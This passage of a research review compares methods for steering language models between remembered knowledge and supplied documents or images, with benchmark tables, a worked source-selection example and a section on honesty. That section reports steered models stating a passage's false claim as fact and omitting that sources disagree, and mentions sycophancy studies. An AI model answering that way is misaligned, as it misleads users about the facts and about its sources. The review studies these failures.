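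On NQSwap, this vector raised the rate of answers from memory by 8 to 48 percentage points in four models, and the rate of answers from context by 6 to 19 points. It did about as well as SpARE and usually better than JuICE and PH3, which change attention heads. The team compared it with eight other control methods but not with a written instruction.

In this comparison, SpARE raised context answers by 3 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whereas its developers reported a gain of 35 points in Llama 3 8B. The figures don't contradict each other, because the models and scoring differ, but a method's measured gain evidently depends heavily on the set-up.

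As a control, Lou and colleagues calculated a vector from a random split of the data and applied it with the same strength setting. It had almost no effect, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Two random groups of prompts have nearly the same average, so the vector would barely have changed the activations unless the team lengthened it to match the real one.

A better control calculated the vector using an irrelevant passage in place of the contradicting one. On the dataset behind JuICE, the original vector raised the share of Llama's answers that came from memory from 15.9% to 86.5%, and the control vector raised it to 74.0%. More than 80% of the increase therefore didn't require a conflict in the prompts used to calculate the vector. The vector may in large part represent the presence of any passage in the prompt.

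Steering towards memory reduced accuracy from 100% to between 81% and 98%, depending on the dataset, even on questions where no passage contradicted the model. These losses can't come from choosing the wrong source, so they indicate that steering does more general damage.

The team then tested whether the vector from simple factual conflicts helped with other tasks that depend on the prompt. Llama gained most on RGB, which supplies deliberately altered documents. Its score rose from 62% to 82%. On two tests of following explicit rules, four models gained only 0.4 to 4.3 points. A vector that increases the use of supplied text may help more with altered documents than with instructions.

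Steering results for code are also uneven. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) studies conflicts over deprecated functions, which a library's developers no longer recommend but a model may remember as current. Success in steering the residual stream towards the remembered or the supplied version depended on the task and on which version was the target. The paper attributes this to training, arguing that a model is easier to steer towards its memory when it has seen the information often, and towards the prompt when its memory is weak. If that is right, a steering strength that suits a well-known library could be too strong for an obscure one.

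### Turning down the MLPs

MLPs supply much of the knowledge a model recalls, so weakening them might make the model rely more on the prompt. For *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected questions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct consistently answered wrongly from memory, then gave it documents containing the right answers. They compared the share of each MLP's neurons that was active when the model's answer agreed with the document and when it didn't. The share differed most in layers 20 to 29 of 32. The researchers switched off the eight MLPs with the largest differences, then trained the model further to use documents.

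The table gives averages over six datasets. The rows for random and lowest layers also include the extra training.

| Version | Document's answer (%) | Memory answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4 | 10.9 |
| Training only | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Suppression only | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| Training, selected MLPs off | 69.5 | 6.2 |
| Training, random MLPs off | 67.7 | 7.2 |
| Training, lowest MLPs off | 62.3 | 7.2 |

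After the training, switching off the selected MLPs does not increase the model's use of documents and reduces its answers from memory by less than one point. Switching off the selected layers works better than switching off random ones, but mainly because switching off random layers does harm.

Other measurements suggest that suppression alone damaged the model, although it looks effective in the table. The suppressed model's replies scored 0.63 for similarity to the document's answer, compared with 0.81 for the unmodified model given the same documents. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the correct answer, rose from 7 to 47. The suppressed model may have included the right words in replies that were otherwise worse.

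Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, avoid choosing layers at all. They put a small adjustable gate on every MLP, which multiplies its output by

gate = maximum × σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the current token's vector, w and b are trained values, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the maximum were 2, the gate could scale an MLP's output by any factor from 0 to 2. All gates start at 1, so the model is unchanged before training. GRPO then adjusts only the gates and rewards correct answers, so training can shift the gates towards either source.

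In an earlier version of the paper, which called the method SHIFT, gated Qwen3-8B scored 70.2% on one question-answering dataset. Training the same number of parameters in another form, with the same algorithm, gave 67.6%, and training the gates on example answers gave 66.4%. The gain is small, but the comparison is fair because it separates the effect of the gates from that of the extra training. The method lowered MMLU scores by less than one point in all six models.

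### Whether the located site is the best place to intervene

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, questioned whether locating a computation shows where to change it. They used a form of activation patching to measure how much each MLP layer mattered for recalling a fact, then edited the weights of different layers to replace the fact. The patching results gave almost no guidance about which layer was best to edit.

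Patching tests where the information normally comes from, while an edit works wherever a change has enough influence on the output. In the ten-layer example used to introduce switch points, London finishes with 8 points and Paris with 6. Adding 3 points to Paris at layer 10 would change the answer, even though nothing relevant normally happens there.

Several results on source conflicts also suggest that the layer or direction where a model's choice is most visible may not be the best target for intervention. Zhang and colleagues' most effective feature in Gemma worked about as well when they added its vector at earlier layers as it did at its own. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' visual steering gained at most 3.8 points, and its best result in InternVL2 came 18 layers before the model's average crossover. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' experiments on obedience to the system prompt, the direction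 that best separated the outcomes barely steered them. The gates in SHIFT needed no localisation, and its developers cite Hase and colleagues as a reason for avoiding localisation.

Where one intervenes still matters, however. Zhao and colleagues found that SpARE worked best in the middle layers, where their probes also detected conflicts best. Minder and colleagues used patching to find the layers that process an instruction, and steering at the end of that range worked. In *ParamMute*, switching off the lowest MLPs undid the benefit of the training.

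Localisation therefore seems useful for narrowing the search to a range of layers, but poor for picking the best layer or feature within that range. Among localisation methods, patching a change of instruction should predict steering better than a probe or the logit lens does, because it tests control.

### Choosing the right source

Steering towards one source limits accuracy, and a better site cannot raise that limit. In an invented example of 100 conflicts, the document is right in 60, memory in 30 and neither in 10. The unmodified model follows the document 70% of the time, whichever source is right, and steering towards the document raises this to 95%.

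| Policy | Correct when the document is right | Correct when memory is right | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 42 | 9 | 51 |
| Steered towards the document | 57 | 1.5 | 58.5 |
| Always follows the document | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Selector, picks the right source 80% of the time | 48 | 24 | 72 |
| Perfect selector | 60 | 30 | 90 |

Always following the document can give the right answer in at most 60 of the 100 cases, while a perfect selector reaches 90. A selector beats the document-only policy if it picks the right source in more than two-thirds of the 90 cases where one exists (60/90 = 0.67). In the remaining 10 cases, the model can only be right by using other information, or avoid an error by declining to answer.

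Most of the benchmarks can't reveal this ceiling, because within each one the same source is always right. The documents in *ParamMute*'s main test are always accurate, so a model that followed every document would score 100%. The altered passages in NQSwap are always false, so a method that steers towards context scores well there by making the model give false answers. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the model should follow the evidence, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that deciding which source to trust might require a second model as a critic.

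SHIFT can in principle choose between memory and the document case by case, since its gates respond to the input. Li and colleagues collected 444 questions on which memory was right and 756 on which the document was right. A simple classifier using the gates' values distinguished the two groups with a score of 0.83, compared with 0.50 before the gates were trained. The 0.50 was inevitable, because all the gates equal 1 before training. The classifier could also separate the groups if the gates responded to some other difference between the two sets of documents, such as signs of alteration. Scoring the answers separately for each group would show more directly whether the model relies on the right source.

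*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the decision more explicit. Trained encoders separately assess whether a passage matches the question in meaning and whether it is factually consistent. A third signal estimates whether the model could answer the question unaided. The method passes all three signals to the model through a short trained prompt, so it doesn't need a switch point. Across seven benchmarks, it reduced the rate at which misleading passages overrode the model's answer by 29.3 percentage points and improved the recovery of missing knowledge by 21.4 points.

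These two gains come from cases in which opposite sources are right. A selector should be able to improve both kinds of case, which a fixed direction can't do. But confidence is an imperfect guide to truth. The model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to each of the questions in *ParamMute*, and a method that relied on the model's confidence would tend to keep those errors.

### Letting the user choose

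Another option is to let the user decide and make the model follow that decision reliably. In *Grounding on Request*, Dassen, Martin and colleagues (2026) do this for conflicts between an image and its caption. They add two invented words to a model's vocabulary, one meaning "use the image" and the other "use the text", and train only the vectors that represent these words.

Their test is stricter than accuracy because it also checks whether the answer changes only when the image does. If an image shows a purple frog, the caption says green, and the user asks for the color in the image, "purple" is correct. If the team then makes the frog in the image orange, a model that is using the image should answer "orange". If they instead change only the caption, the answer should stay "purple".

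The training uses the same pairs of images. It rewards the model for lowering the probability of "purple" and raising that of "orange" after the edit:

fall in old answer = log P(purple, original image) − log P(purple, edited image)

rise in new answer = log P(orange, edited image) − log P(orange, original image)

Both values can be positive even when the answer stays the same. If "purple" falls from 70% to 50% and "orange" rises from 5% to 30%, the model still answers "purple", so the team separately measured how often the answer changed. The table gives percentages averaged over three models (2 to 4 billion parameters) and four sets of images. "Follows edit" means the model was right both before and after a change to the requested source.

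| Method | Image requested: correct | Follows edit | Text requested: correct | Follows edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 55.5 | 36.7 | 84.8 | 78.4 |
| Trained vector before the prompt | 74.2 | 63.0 | 97.9 | 96.8 |
| Invented word | 80.0 | 66.4 | 94.0 | 91.7 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | 91.1 | 80.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

With a written instruction, about a third of the correct answers about images did not follow the edit. The trained methods were all much more reliable. On colours, shapes and other values absent from training, LoRA's lead over the invented word shrank from 13.6 to 4.9 points, although LoRA trains thousands of times as many parameters.

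The result is another case of good control without localisation, since the team changed nothing inside the network's layers. It also looks better than the small gains from visual steering, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. The models chose from fixed lists of answers, so the results don't show how the method would work in open conversation.

On full frames of news footage, the invented word made Qwen3.5-4B follow a change of image in only 20.2% of cases, below the 25% expected from guessing. Cropping the frame to the relevant region raised this to 48.6%, so a model can select the right source and still fail to find the evidence in it.

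The editing test would also suit text methods. If steering makes a model use a document, changing the document should change the answer. But if steering only weakens the answer from memory, the model may give an answer that matches neither source.

### Three aims for honesty

Controlling which source a model uses is related to honesty, but researchers could have three different aims, and success at one can work against another. They may want the model to follow a designated source, to report the answer it internally favours, or to disclose that its sources disagree.

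Researchers have tested the first aim thoroughly, through all the methods above that steer or train a model towards a named source. Achieving it doesn't by itself make a model honest. *ContextFocus* (2026), which steers Llama-3.1-8B at layer 13, gives an example in which a passage claims that the United Kingdom's currency is the Swedish krona. Without steering, the model answered that the currency was the pound sterling, not the krona, but with steering it stated as fact that it was the krona. The paper counts this as an improvement in faithfulness to the context, but the steered answer is false and no longer mentions the disagreement.

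Testing honesty requires an independent measure of what the model favours. Steering towards memory doesn't provide one, because it restores the answer the model gives without the passage. Good evidence in the passage may give the model reason to change that answer, and the new answer would then be honest. The sycophancy studies looked for an internal preference with the logit lens and probes, but finding a readable answer in a middle layer isn't enough to show that the model believes it. The intervention studies score only the model's output, so they don't test whether it matches what the model favours given both sources.

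Disclosure of the conflict has received the least attention, and common scoring methods can penalise it. Lou and colleagues sort replies by whether they contain only the memory answer, only the context answer, both or neither, and their main results count only the first two groups. A reply such as "The passage says Lyon, but the capital is Paris" contains both answers, so it does not count as a success for steering towards either one. Lou and colleagues also observed mixed or hesitant replies at intermediate steering strengths, some of which may have disclosed the conflict.

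In one of SHIFT's two published examples, the model clearly disclosed a conflict. The document falsely named Mike Pompeo as national security adviser, and the model answered John Bolton and added that the document conflicted with established knowledge. In the other example, the document correctly named the winners of the 1994 Turing Award, and the model gave the right names and added that the document agreed with established facts. But without the document, the original model had named two different people. If SHIFT's memory still contained that error, its reply did not disclose the conflict and implied that there was none.

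Two examples can't show how often this happens. A test of disclosure would need prompts where the sources agree as well as prompts where they conflict, to count both the conflicts a model fails to mention and the ones it invents.
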